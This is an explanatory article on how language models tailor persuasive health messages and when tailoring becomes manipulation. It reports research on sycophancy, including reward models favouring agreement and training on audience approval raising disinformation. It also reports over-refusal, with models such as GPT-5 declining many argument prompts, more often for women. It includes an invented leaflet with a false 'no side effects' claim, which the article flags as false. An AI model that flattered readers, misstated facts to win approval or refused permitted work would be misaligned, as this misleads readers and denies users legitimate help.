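# How language models tailor persuasive health messages to their readers, and when tailoring becomes manipulation

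## What it means for a model to tailor a health message

A tailored health message is a piece of health information or advice fitted to the people who will read it. A vaccination leaflet for new parents and one for university students can report the same facts and recommend the same injection, and still use different examples and answer different worries. People in health departments, charities and companies have long written such versions by hand. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write them on request. A communications officer types "write a short message about the HPV vaccine for rural parents" and has a draft within seconds. (HPV, the human papillomavirus, is a common virus that can cause cancer.)

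The officer usually wants to persuade as well as inform. Niederdeppe, Boyd and colleagues (2024), in *Strategies for Effective Public Health Communication in a Complex Information Environment*, distinguish communication that supports an informed decision from communication that aims to persuade, and add that the two often intertwine. When a message does both, it matters a good deal what changes from one reader to the next.

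### Segmentation, targeting and tailoring

Audience segmentation means dividing a public into smaller groups whose members are alike in a way that matters for the message. The groups may be defined by demographic traits, such as age or place of residence, by psychological traits, such as attitudes to risk, or by both. In *Targeted Versus Nontargeted Communication About Electronic Nicotine Delivery Systems*, Yang, Liu and Popova (2018) identified three groups of American smokers for messages about e-cigarettes. "Young Enthusiasts" vaped several times a week and saw it as part of their identity. "Older Freedom Smokers" were set in their habit and had little patience with being told what to do. "Reluctant Smokers" wanted to quit but had never tried e-cigarettes as an aid.

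Targeting is writing a message for a group, while tailoring, in the strict sense, is writing it for an individual. *Improving photoprotection in adults with xeroderma pigmentosum*, a study of people with a rare disorder that makes them extremely sensitive to sunlight, quotes a definition by Kreuter, Strecher and Glassman. It requires a message to be aimed at one specific person and based on characteristics that are unique to that person, related to the outcome and identified through an individual assessment. A programme meets this definition if it asks a smoker when she smokes and why her last attempt to quit failed, then writes to her about her answers. *Understanding tailoring in communicating about health* lists the techniques of tailoring as personalisation, feedback and content matching.

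Most requests for language models to tailor a health message don't involve tailoring in the strict sense, which requires assessing the individual reader. A prompt such as "Write this for a rural woman who left school at sixteen" describes a category of reader, so the result is strictly targeting. In everyday usage, "tailoring" commonly covers both practices, which is convenient when discussing language models because the same model can do both.

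Yang and colleagues also distinguish between matched messages, which address the reader's own group, mismatched messages, which address another group, and generic messages, which address everyone.

### How a model comes to write for an audience

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model learns in two stages. During pre-training, the model learns to predict what comes next in a huge collection of books, articles and online conversations. Predicting a forum discussion well requires some representation of the people in it, including their goals and ways of writing, so Marks and colleagues compare the trained model to an author who has to understand a cast of characters. During post-training, developers adjust the model so that its replies are closer to the ones they prefer.

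Their account concerns the people who speak in a text, but it can be extended to the people a text addresses, since the writing in a farming magazine or a parenting forum also reflects its readers. The words "for rural parents" therefore make some continuations more probable than others, whether the association is accurate or a stereotype. *Reading Between the Prompts (2025)* defines a stereotype as an overgeneralisation about an individual based on that person's demographic group.

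A request can tell the model an audience trait, meaning a characteristic of the reader such as gender, residence or education. In *Who Gets Which Message?*, Islam (2026) asked three models for short messages on energy and climate, keeping the position the same and changing only the audience's gender and age. Messages for men and for young people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and for older people relied more on warmth, care and traditional themes. The differences grew when the requests also gave a theme and a region, as a real campaign would. These results show that naming a trait can change how a model writes, but the study did not test health messages such as vaccine leaflets.

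A model can also infer a trait that the user hasn't stated. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested five models, all small by current standards, on 50 sets of matched conversations. In one version, the user gave hints that people associate with a race, gender or age group, such as foods, hobbies or slang, and in the other, neutral filler replaced the hints. Every conversation ended with the same request for five film recommendations. Hints associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints associated with white users didn't change any model's recommendations. In the conditions where the shift was strong, the more a hint altered a model's internal activity, the more the recommendations changed. Removing this internal change while the model was writing could suppress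 the shift, often more effectively than instructing the model to ignore demographics.

Yan and colleagues also combined hints. Two traits together moved the recommendations 28 to 38% less than the sum of their separate effects, so adding the "rural" changes to the "woman" changes is unlikely to predict a message for a rural woman. The experiment's results may not apply to the officer who asks for a leaflet, because the hints described the person typing, whereas the officer is describing somebody else.

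A model's answers also depend on how the prompt conveys a trait. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results (2026)* compares stated traits, names and conversation histories as ways of signalling the same identity. On two of its tests, stating a race moved the results in the opposite direction from a conversation history suggesting that race. Models also differ in how much they adapt. In *Contextual StereoSet (2026)*, DeepSeek and Grok models' rates of choosing stereotyped answers changed by roughly 12 percentage points depending on whether the implied observer seemed similar or dissimilar, while Claude Haiku's rate barely changed. Asking a model whether it has adapted its answer is an unreliable check, since *Reading Between the Prompts* cites earlier work in which models did not acknowledge doing so.

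### Training that rewards agreement

Post-training also pushes models toward sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Because users are sometimes right, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement, where the model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified.

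In a common form of post-training, people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to those choices, which is a program that gives any answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what this does to agreement. In the idealised case, training reweights the answers the model would have given anyway:

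new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how hard the training pushes. Suppose a user states a false belief, and before training a share p of the model's answers agree with it. Let a be the average of e^(β × reward) among the agreeing answers, c the same average among the correcting answers, and Z the average over all answers. Then

change in the rate of agreement = p × (1 − p) × (a − c) / Z

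Agreement rises exactly when the reward for agreeing, a, is larger than the reward for not agreeing, c. With invented values of a = 1.5 and c = 1, a model that initially agrees 20% of the time (p = 0.2) comes to agree about 27% of the time. If it initially agrees only 1% of the time (p = 0.01), the same rewards add only half a percentage point. On this account, the rewards mostly cause errors on facts that the model already gets wrong some of the time.

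Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They added a user's wrong belief to factual questions, then used reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers then had a model generate several answers and keep the top-scoring one, agreement increased on those prompts and fell on the others, as the formula predicts.

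Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the human choices themselves and found a weaker preference for agreeable answers than is usually assumed. In all three datasets, raters chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, but the margin ranged from 10.6 percentage points down to 1.5, and it was often largest where the user was right. On false moral and interpersonal claims, raters on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in Community Alignment, which recruited across five countries, slightly disfavoured it. The two studies are reasonably consistent if raters have no general preference for flattery and the bias is limited to particular kinds of prompt.

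Pressure comes from language models that developers use as judges, with written criteria for a good answer, as well as from human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write such criteria for values like empathy and supportiveness, and some of them implicitly rewarded agreement. The criteria for "social harmony" favoured avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on criteria that stressed 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria stressed the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it, but empathy and supportiveness are qualities a health department would ask for in a leaflet.

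All of this concerns a model pleasing its user. With a tailored leaflet, the user is the communications officer, but the person to please is an imagined reader who never takes part in the conversation. Bending a message towards what that reader supposedly likes or believes is therefore sycophancy only by analogy, and can fairly be called "sycophancy-like tailoring". Pleasing the user could plausibly lead to it, because the officer will approve of a draft that sounds right for rural parents, and the model relies on its associations for what rural parents think. This is an inference from how the training works, and none of the experiments on sycophancy described above tests it.

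The closest evidence is *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), which trained two small models directly on the approval of a simulated audience. The models wrote sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts, and another model, playing 20 different characters, chose the versions it preferred. Training on the preferred versions made the texts more successful, but it also increased misrepresentation, disinformation or another measured harm in nine of ten comparisons, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. Some increases were small in absolute terms. For instance, the share of one model's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. In the one exception, disinformation fell in the same model's social media posts. None of the tasks involved health, and an ordinary request for a leaflet involves no such training, so the study shows what pursuing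 an audience's approval can do but gives little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

### Tone, emphasis, and facts or advice

Two versions of a message can differ in tone, in what they choose to emphasise, or in the facts and advice they contain. An invented message about the HPV vaccine, written for parents in general, might read:

> HPV is a common virus that can cause cancer in women and men. The vaccine can prevent most of those cancers, and it works best before a child is exposed to the virus. A sore arm is common and serious reactions are rare. Ask for the vaccine at your child's next check-up.

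An equally invented version for rural parents:

> Around here, folks look out for each other's kids. HPV is a common virus that can cause cancer, and the vaccine can prevent most of those cancers. We know the clinic is a long drive, so you can save a trip by asking for the vaccine at your child's next check-up. It has no side effects. And if your family would rather wait a few years, that works just as well.

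The opening sentence changes the tone. Some rural parents will find it friendly and others patronising, but it gives nobody a reason to act differently. Other changes in tone can also change the factual claim. Islam's measure of persuasive force counts words of certainty such as "will" and "must" against hedges such as "might" and "could", and in a health message those words also indicate how strong the evidence is. Saying that a vaccine "will" prevent cancer rather than "might" makes a stronger claim about what it does.

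Mentioning the long drive changes the message's emphasis. Both versions recommend the same action at the same visit, but the rural one adds a practical reason that many of its readers may share. Yang and colleagues similarly varied the emphasis of three messages encouraging smokers to quit cigarettes. The messages for Older Freedom Smokers and Reluctant Smokers concentrated on e-cigarettes as a way to quit. Young Enthusiasts, many of whom already understood that e-cigarettes could be used this way, read more about their risks.

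Omissions are harder to classify. The rural version leaves out "in women and men", and a parent with only sons could conclude that the vaccine isn't relevant to them. An omission counts as a change of fact, rather than of emphasis, if it could alter the reader's decision.

The last two sentences of the rural version change the factual core of the message, which is the facts, risks, uncertainties and recommended action that should stay the same in every version. The claim of no side effects is false, and the reassurance about waiting contradicts the point that the vaccine works best before exposure. The reassurance also resembles sycophancy, because it gives rural parents the answer a reluctant parent would like, on the assumption that they are reluctant.

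Anyone who receives a draft that a model has written for readers with a particular trait has three questions to settle. The first is whether the model changes its text because of the trait, or whether two drafts for the same audience would differ as much. Comparing texts can answer this. The second is whether the change helps readers understand the choice and act on it, which depends on how real readers respond. The third is whether somebody is using the reader through a message that bypasses her reasoning instead of informing it. Answering this requires a judgement about the method of persuasion as well as its result.

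## Deciding which reader traits a health message should respond to

The communications officer makes the first decision before the model drafts anything, by typing "for rural parents" instead of "for parents". There may be a good reason to specify "rural", such as the nearest clinic being an hour's drive away or a survey showing that few local parents have heard of HPV. The word may also be there only because the campaign plan has a line for rural residents. The model will write a rural version either way, so the officer has to supply the reason.

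### What a trait can change

Some traits affect which medical facts apply to a reader. Chest pain is the most common sign of a heart attack in both sexes, but women are more likely than men to also have nausea, breathlessness, or pain in the jaw or back. This is a medical reason to mention sex in a leaflet on warning signs. It isn't necessarily a reason to print separate leaflets, since a man who has read only the men's version may have to recognise his wife's heart attack.

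Other traits affect how well a reader can act on the advice. *Tailoring in eHealth lifestyle interventions targeting people with cardiometabolic conditions* (Van Mellaert, Kreuzberg et al., 2026) reviewed 27 digital programmes for people with low incomes, little schooling or other social disadvantages who had, or were at risk of, conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. One programme accounted for the price and local availability of the foods it recommended, and another ran over the web because its users lived far away. In another, people whose messages mentioned nearby exercise facilities reached higher daily step counts. "Rural" is only a rough stand-in for distance, because some rural readers live next door to the clinic and some city readers have no car. If distance is the reason for tailoring, it makes more sense to put the distance in the prompt than the word "rural".

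Reading level affects whether people understand the message. Participants in several of the programmes preferred short, simple sentences in everyday words. Van Mellaert and colleagues point out that much of the general public might value the same thing, so it usually makes sense to write everybody's leaflet plainly. Simplifying the content as well as the wording is riskier. One programme gave all its users material meant for people with little health knowledge, and those who already knew most of it lost motivation. Somebody who left school at sixteen may still know a great deal about the diabetes they have had for ten years.

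The invented HPV leaflet for rural parents opens with "Around here, folks look out for each other's kids", which responds only to the readers' identity. This opening can be justified only if readers pay more attention to a message that seems meant for them, or think better of it, and that claim about persuasion needs evidence.

### How much tailoring achieved before language models

Researchers tested tailored health messages for decades before language models could write them. Typically, people filled in a questionnaire and a program chose suitable prewritten paragraphs. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found that this helped a little on average. *Does tailoring matter?* (2007) pooled 57 studies of tailored printed material, with 58,454 participants, and found an average effect on health behaviour of r = .074. This correlation would be 0 if tailoring made no difference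 and 1 if it fully determined the outcome. In a trial with two equal groups where half of all participants change their behaviour, that correlation would mean that about 54% of the tailored group change, compared with 46% of the other group.

*A meta-analysis of computer-tailored interventions for health behavior change* (Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, 2010) pooled 88 programmes and found benefits for all four behaviours it examined: quitting smoking, exercising, eating well and attending breast screening. In the tailored groups, 56% of women had mammograms at the recommended intervals, compared with 50% in the control groups, according to a summary in *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA*. A gain of six percentage points would be worthwhile for a health department that writes to 100,000 women. The effects faded after the programmes ended, but programmes that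 repeatedly reassessed people and updated their messages did better over time than those that assessed them once.

The size of the benefit also depends on what researchers compare the tailored message with. In *A systematic review of three approaches for constructing physical activity messages*, tailored messages led to significantly more activity in all six studies where the control group received no message about exercise, but in only one of the six where it received a generic one. Three more of those six showed a weaker trend or a benefit for some participants. *Preventing the Obesity Epidemic by Second Generation Tailored Health Communication* lists six studies, out of 23, in which tailoring added nothing. An officer who will send a leaflet anyway needs to know whether a tailored one works better than a generic one, and the evidence for that is weaker than the overall averages suggest.

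The evidence for tailoring is even weaker for disadvantaged readers. Of the 27 programmes that Van Mellaert and colleagues reviewed, 15 did not evaluate their tailoring at all. The other 12 mostly asked participants or experts whether the material seemed relevant and appealing, and only four compared it with an untailored version. In three studies, participants were also better off than intended, because better-off people were more likely to join. The programmes may well have helped people with little money or schooling, but in most cases it is unclear whether the tailoring contributed.

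### Segmenting by beliefs and behaviour

The effects may be small partly because many messages respond to the wrong traits. Two 45-year-old women in the same village may avoid a vaccine for opposite reasons, one because she fears side effects and the other because she thinks the disease is trivial. A message can address either belief, but a writer who knows only the women's age, sex and location can't tell which one to address. Yang and colleagues used this reasoning to divide smokers into three groups. They drew on segmentation models in which a person's attitudes, perceived risks and past behaviour are more useful than membership of a large social group, because these are closer to the decision the message is meant to change.

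*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior* (Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues, 2022), the largest meta-analysis in the field, broadly supports this. It pooled 702 experiments on messages matched to people's motives, such as their goals, values and needs. The average effect was r = .20, while earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of matching, mostly to demographic traits or to beliefs unconnected with values, had usually found less than .10. The gap is probably smaller in practice. The .20 combines attitudes and intentions with behaviour, whereas the .074 for printed material covers behaviour only. The effects were also larger when the comparison message conflicted with the reader's motives and when the experimenters had induced the motive instead of measuring it, neither of which a health department can arrange.

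Better segments don't always make messages more effective, either. When Yang and colleagues showed all three messages to 580 smokers, the message written for a smoker's own group mostly did no better than the other two at changing beliefs about risk or the intention to quit. The messages overlapped in content, so they may have been too similar for the match to matter.

Beliefs are also harder to find out than age or address. Hirai, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a new segmentation algorithm for "precontemplation" stage in lifestyle change*, sorted Japanese adults at risk of lifestyle-related disease into seven groups by attitudes such as fear of illness, busyness and a habit of putting things off. They then tested messages on 4,900 people. The two most responsive groups showed effects of 0.28 to 0.35 standard deviations, respectable for a short text, while people who both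 procrastinated and resisted improvement responded to very little. The full sorting used 26 variables, too many for routine use, so the researchers also made a nine-question version. It put only 50.7% of people in the same group as the full analysis. That is much better than chance, but about half of readers would still get a message meant for another group.

Whether this matters depends on what a wrong guess costs. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025), in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance?*, distinguish a message that is merely irrelevant to a reader's motives from one that conflicts with them. In an experiment with 1,101 Americans, political appeals that clashed with the reader's values did more harm than matching appeals did good. An earlier experiment on volunteering found that messages put people off more when they conflicted with a motive those people held strongly.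 Neither experiment concerned health, but the arithmetic carries over. If a correct guess gains g compared with a generic message, a wrong one loses c, and the guess is right with probability q, then tailoring pays on average only when

q > c / (g + c)

If a message that clashes with a reader's traits loses one and a half times as much persuasive effect as a matching message gains, tailoring helps on average only when the guess about the reader is right more than 60% of the time. A wrong guess does little harm if it only adds something irrelevant, such as mentioning the long drive to a reader who lives near the clinic. An appeal to traditional family values could do more harm if a rural reader doesn't share them.

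### Surface cues and deeper cultural tailoring

Culture is the trait that a message can most easily appear to respond to without doing so. Surface tailoring changes names, pictures, voices and clothing so that the people in a message resemble its readers, for example by putting a photograph of a Somali family above a standard salad recipe. Deeper tailoring changes the substance to fit what a group values and how its members live, for example by offering a healthier version of a dish the family already cooks. Participants in the programmes that Van Mellaert and colleagues reviewed liked healthier versions of traditional recipes, and some preferred the opinions of local experts to national guidelines. They also wanted pictures suited to their age and culture, so surface cues have some value. But these cues are much easier for a model to produce, since changing a name or greeting requires no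 knowledge of anybody's circumstances.

Simenec, Ibrahim and Ferguson (2026), in *Disseminating Health Prevention Programs Using AI-Crafted, Culturally Tailored Ads*, used both kinds. They made four one-minute video advertisements for an online programme that teaches Somali American teenagers about nutrition and the tactics of junk-food advertising. They took the themes from earlier focus groups with Somali American adolescents and used ChatGPT to draft the scripts. A community member reviewed the scripts, and two teenage advisers helped choose the characters' skin tone, voices and clothing. The researchers then ran a pilot test with 42 people to check that the intended themes came across.

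The researchers then randomly assigned 230 Somali American adolescents, aged 11 to 19, to watch one of four advertisements. Two were culturally tailored, and two resembled the health advertising that teenagers normally see online. Each pair had one version for younger viewers and one for older viewers. Cultural tailoring raised liking by about 0.7 points on a nine-point scale, perceived relevance by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and intention to use the programme by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Tailoring to age made no detectable difference to any of these. Cultural tailoring also raised intentions more among participants who identified strongly as Somali, although the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the main results. If this pattern holds up, even a campaign designed for Somali Americans would need to account for how strongly each person identifies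 as Somali.

Simenec and colleagues see their results as an answer to an earlier meta-analysis, which concluded that culturally adapting digital health programmes might not be worth the effort. Their process was inexpensive, but the two kinds of advertisement differed in more than culture. The prompts for the tailored scripts asked for evidence and motivational language, while those for the ordinary scripts asked for exaggerated claims and testimonials, because focus-group members had described typical advertisements that way. Teenagers of any background might prefer the advertisement with evidence. The study also measured intentions rather than sign-ups, and since AI tools helped make all four videos, it can't show whether AI made them better or worse.

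### Asking readers about AI-written exercise messages

A less ambitious check is to ask readers whether anything in a message is wrong for them. In *Acceptability of Generative AI-authored Messages for Promoting Physical Activity*, Tabaczynski, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 630 adults aged 40 or over read 80 AI-written text messages that encouraged them to move more or sit less. On average, each participant marked about four messages (4.9%) as culturally insensitive and about five (6.1%) as having some other quality problem.

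These figures are low, but the University of Michigan's *A pocket-sized personal trainer*, an account of the same survey, mentions about 18 rounds of internal review in which the team revised its prompts and checked the results. An officer who pastes a first draft into a leaflet shouldn't expect the same rate. Most complaints about quality concerned relevance. Readers objected to suggestions to dance ("I don't dance") or to stand while drinking their morning coffee ("I don't drink coffee"). Nobody could have predicted those objections from the reader's age, which was the trait the messages were tailored to.

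Half of the participants knew beforehand that AI had written the messages, and they tended to mark more of them as culturally insensitive than the other half did. The survey therefore measured attitudes to AI as well as to the text. It did not measure whether anyone exercised more, which would require trials comparing tailored messages with plain ones.

### Group averages and individual readers

As the complaints about coffee and dancing illustrate, groups can differ on average while their members differ far more from one another. Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025) collected data that show both kinds of difference in *PHORECAST*. They showed 1,095 American adults posters from a set of 37 on subjects such as smoking, vaccination and mental health. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how concerned, motivated, afraid or hopeful each poster made them feel, and reported their demographic traits, personality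 and existing opinions.

The groups differed in their views on smoking and in their reactions to the posters. Men and women held similar opinions beforehand, but women's concern rose slightly more after they saw the posters. Libertarians were the most open to smoking. White participants reacted more strongly to threatening posters, and Hispanic participants to posters that stressed what people can do for themselves. Some of the patterns would surprise a writer who relied on stereotypes. For example, people who hadn't finished high school were less concerned than others about the risks of smoking, but they were less open to smoking. A leaflet meant to talk them out of wanting cigarettes would have been wrong for even the average member of the group.

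These averages need some caution because the participants don't represent the country. Qadri and colleagues recruited them through LinkedIn and a website where people exchange surveys. Most were between 18 and 44, and the researchers warn that few were Asian, Hispanic or older.

To test how well such traits predict one person's reaction, the researchers trained a small language model on part of the data and used it to predict individual ratings. With demographic traits alone, it predicted the exact rating about 31% of the time, compared with about 16% for a random baseline. Using the person's opinions on the topic from before they saw the poster gave about 33%. When predictions within two points of the rating counted as correct, accuracy was 75% with demographic traits and 66% for the random baseline. Education was the most useful single demographic trait under this looser scoring, but leaving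 it out lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. Gender and race made even less difference.

The model did far better, at 78%, when it had the same person's other reactions to the same poster. Some of that improvement is almost circular, because someone who reports being worried by a poster will usually report being concerned by it too. No officer has those reactions before sending a leaflet. An officer usually has the demographic profile, and predictions from it missed the exact answer for more than two readers in three. A difference between group averages can still help an officer decide which poster to print for a whole district, but it gives much less reason to tell one woman that, as a woman, she will be worried about something.

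### A short decision procedure

Before adding a trait to a prompt, the officer can ask three questions about it.

1. **Is the trait known or guessed?** A reader's answer on a form or the address on an appointment letter is usually good enough. A guess based on a name or a way of writing is not, unless being wrong would cost almost nothing. When in doubt, the generic message is the safer one, and useful details can go to everybody. A line about free transport to the clinic does no harm to readers who don't need it.

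2. **What evidence links the trait to the message?** A difference in symptoms needs medical evidence, a sentence about travel needs the actual distance, and an argument against a particular worry needs some sign that these readers have it. If the only link is that the trait brings a certain style to mind, for the officer or for the model, it should stay out of the prompt.

3. **Would the reader accept its use?** One test is to imagine a line at the top of the leaflet that explains why the reader received this version. "Because you live 40 miles from the clinic" would bother few people, while "because you left school at sixteen" would insult many. The officer can also show the draft to several members of the audience, including some who fit the label loosely, and ask what they would change.

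In the rural HPV leaflet, the sentence about the long drive passes if the department has checked where its readers live. The sentence about folks looking out for each other's kids fails on the second question unless someone has asked rural parents and found that it helps.

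## Checking whether a model writes differently for women and men

Suppose the health department's officer asks a model for one HPV leaflet for mothers and another for fathers, and gets two different texts. This proves very little on its own, because a model usually picks its words partly at random and often writes different texts for the same request. To find out whether the word "mothers" caused the difference, the officer needs many pairs of drafts and a way to tell whether they differ in a consistent direction.

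### Paired prompts

Paired prompts are identical except for one audience trait. One prompt might ask for a message persuading "my female coworker" to swap lunch shifts, and the other would replace "female" with "male". Random variation will make the message to the woman warmer in some pairs and the message to the man warmer in others. If the message to the woman is warmer far more often over many pairs, the stated gender is the only plausible cause, because nothing else in the prompts differed.

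Pauli, Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text*, ran this test on 13 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and several versions of Llama. They used 150 requests for a message to one person, such as a friend, boss or neighbour, and 150 requests for an argument on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each request had a female and a male version, and each model answered each version once, in two or three sentences.

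Only 14 of the message requests and six of the argument requests concerned health, and none asked for anything like a patient leaflet. The instructions also described the model as a skilled rhetorician "who knows how to persuade different target groups", which encourages it to tailor. An officer who asks for a leaflet aimed at mothers encourages tailoring in a similar way, so the test is a reasonable guide to campaign work. It may overstate how much a model tailors when somebody merely mentions that a coworker is a woman.

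### Scoring the pairs

Reading 150 pairs for each of 13 models would take people a long time, so Pauli and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge to compare the two texts in each pair on 19 categories of persuasive language. The categories include the three appeals of classical rhetoric (to logic, emotion and the speaker's credibility), six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as scarcity and liking, and tones such as "direct" and "affectionate". Two categories come from social psychology. "Agentic" language is about achievement, independence and decisiveness, while "communal" language is about warmth and relationships.

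For each category the judge gave a score from −3 (much more of it in the second text) to +3 (much more in the first). Model judges often favour whichever text they see first, or whichever they see last, so the researchers ran every comparison twice. Let ε_a be the score with the woman's text first and ε_b the score with the man's text first. The order-corrected score is

ε = ½ (ε_a − ε_b)

The minus sign is there because swapping the texts reverses the meaning of the scale. Averaging the corrected scores over all n pairs gives the mean difference for category j:

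D_j = (1/n) × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_n)

A positive D_j means that the women's texts contain more of the category, and a negative one that the men's texts do. The total gap adds up the sizes of these differences over all categories, ignoring their signs:

G = |D_1| + |D_2| + … + |D_19|

Here is an invented example, with four pairs of HPV leaflets for mothers and fathers scored on "affectionate":

| Pair | Mothers' text first (ε_a) | Fathers' text first (ε_b) | Corrected score (ε) |
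|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |

In pair 2 the judge favored whichever text came first, and the correction removes that bias. The mean difference is (1.5 + 0 + 1 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.5, so the mothers' leaflets are somewhat more affectionate. If the only other categories were "direct", at −0.4, and "formal", at 0.1, the total gap would be 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.0. Adding the numbers with their signs would give only 0.2, because the extra affection for mothers would partly cancel the extra directness for fathers.

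To check whether a mean difference could be due to chance, Pauli and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the corrected scores by size and checks whether the positive and negative ones balance. Four pairs are too few for this test. Even if all the scores have the same sign, at least six pairs must show some difference for the result to reach the usual 5% significance level.

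The total gap needs more careful interpretation than the separate averages. Several categories overlap, so one warm sentence can raise the scores for "affectionate", "communal" and "liking". Ignoring the signs also lets random noise add to the gap. If a model's writing didn't depend on gender, and its corrected scores scattered around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each average over 150 pairs would still miss zero by about 0.065, and the total gap would be about 1.2. The gap is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, which is how Pauli and colleagues used it, but a gap above zero isn't enough to show that a model writes differently for women and men.

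### What the models wrote

All 13 models wrote differently for women and men, mostly in the same directions. Texts for women tended to be more affectionate, polite, friendly and communal, with more compliments, more focus on the relationship and more appeals to emotion. Texts for men were more direct and agentic, focused more on getting the task done, and relied more on logic and evidence. With 19 tests per model at the 5% level, about one category per model would be significant by chance, but the same categories and directions would not keep recurring across models.

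Some differences are visible without scoring. When told to ask a friend for a charitable donation, Llama 3.3 praised a female friend's "generosity and compassion" and told a male friend he was "someone I respect". Its political arguments used the word "family" 62 times for women and 32 times for men, and "innovation" twice for women and 27 times for men. Seven of its messages to men contained "bro".

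The texts in one pair differed greatly in content as well as tone. To argue against a carbon tax, Llama 3.3 wrote about grocery bills and the burden on single mothers in the text for women, and about job losses in male-dominated industries in the text for men. The two texts would give readers different ideas of what the tax does. If a model did this in a leaflet about a medicine, mothers and fathers might read about different risks.

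Newer models did not necessarily treat women and men more alike. GPT-5's messages had a significantly larger total gap than those of the older GPT-4.1. Pauli and colleagues found no significant relationship between a model's average text length and its gap, although longer texts could leave more room for differences.

GPT-5-mini, the only model tested outside English, showed broadly the same differences when it answered in 15 other languages, including Danish, Chinese and Turkish. The size of the gap had no detectable relationship with gender inequality in the countries where those languages are spoken. A department that publishes in several languages therefore has no reason to expect the problem to disappear in one of them, although the scores are less reliable outside English. For Vietnamese, the measured gap changed by about half when the judge read English translations of the same texts.

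The researchers excluded three models from the political half of the study because the models so often refused to write arguments. GPT-5 refused 77% of the argument prompts, GPT-5-mini 58.7% and Claude Opus 4.1 43%. None of the 13 models refused a message prompt. The results for arguments therefore cover the ten remaining models and 140 requests, because the researchers also removed ten requests that some of those ten models had refused.

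GPT-5 refused to write 84.7% of the arguments for a female audience and 69.3% of those for a male one. The other two models also refused more often for women, but by smaller margins. A score that compares two texts can't measure this difference, because a refusal leaves no text to compare. Anyone who repeats the test should count the refusals for each group before looking at the wording.

Pauli and colleagues used the same method to vary the sender's motive. One version asked a friend to come hiking "because" the sender wanted to spend time together, and the other did so "pretending that" this was the reason. Some models wrote much the same message either way. When the messages differed, the insincere requests tended to produce more emotional and playful texts, and the sincere ones more formal texts. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 35% of the insincere requests.

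### Whether the judge shares the stereotype

GPT-4o was trained on much the same kind of writing as the models it was judging. If it associates women with warmth, it might score a text as warm because the text is addressed to a woman. *BiasScope* (2026) lists gender stereotypes among the known biases of model judges, which tend to give higher marks to answers that fit traditional roles, such as nursing for women and engineering for men, than to equally good answers that don't. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that even strong judges, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are highly susceptible to several of the 12 kinds of judging bias it covers.

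In one of several checks on their judge, Pauli and colleagues replaced words such as "woman" and "man" in the texts by Llama 3.3 with neutral ones and scored everything again. The ranking of the 19 categories hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. This result is less informative for the messages, only 11 to 13% of which contained such words, than for the arguments, where 98% of the women's texts and 73% of the men's did. But a neutral version of an argument still gives the judge a fairly good clue about gender if it mentions reproductive rights.

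A second judge, Qwen2.5, ranked the categories similarly, with correlations of 0.85 for messages and 0.81 for arguments. Two models can share a stereotype, so the researchers also had seven volunteers compare the messages and 11 paid workers compare the arguments. For each pair, they chose which text was warmer or more emotional and which was more practical or direct. They picked the text written for women as warmer and the text written for men as more practical significantly more often than not.

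The same people agreed poorly about individual pairs. Their agreement was as low as 0.09 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The judge also gave consistent scores in both orders only 75% of the time for messages and 81% for arguments. A tendency can be clear over 150 pairs but impossible to see in one, so an officer who compares one leaflet for mothers with one for fathers and notices no difference has learned little about the model.

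These checks support the direction of the differences better than their size. A rank correlation compares only the order of the categories, so a judge that doubled every difference would still correlate perfectly with one that didn't. In *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026), for example, fourteen models rated descriptions of employees, and their average ratings correlated at about 0.98 with those of human raters, whether or not the researchers had swapped the gendered names and pronouns. Yet the models rated the unattractive profiles about half a point lower than people did. Agreement with people is also a limited test for stereotypes, because people hold them too.

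Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of gender more directly in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They asked six models, including GPT-4o, to judge which of two answers or stories was better. They attached invented labels about who wrote each one, then swapped the labels. Swapping "male" and "female" moved the models' choices by between −6 and +4 percentage points, with no consistent direction. Labels about education mattered far more. On creative writing, Qwen3's choices shifted by 74 percentage points towards whichever story was labelled "educated".

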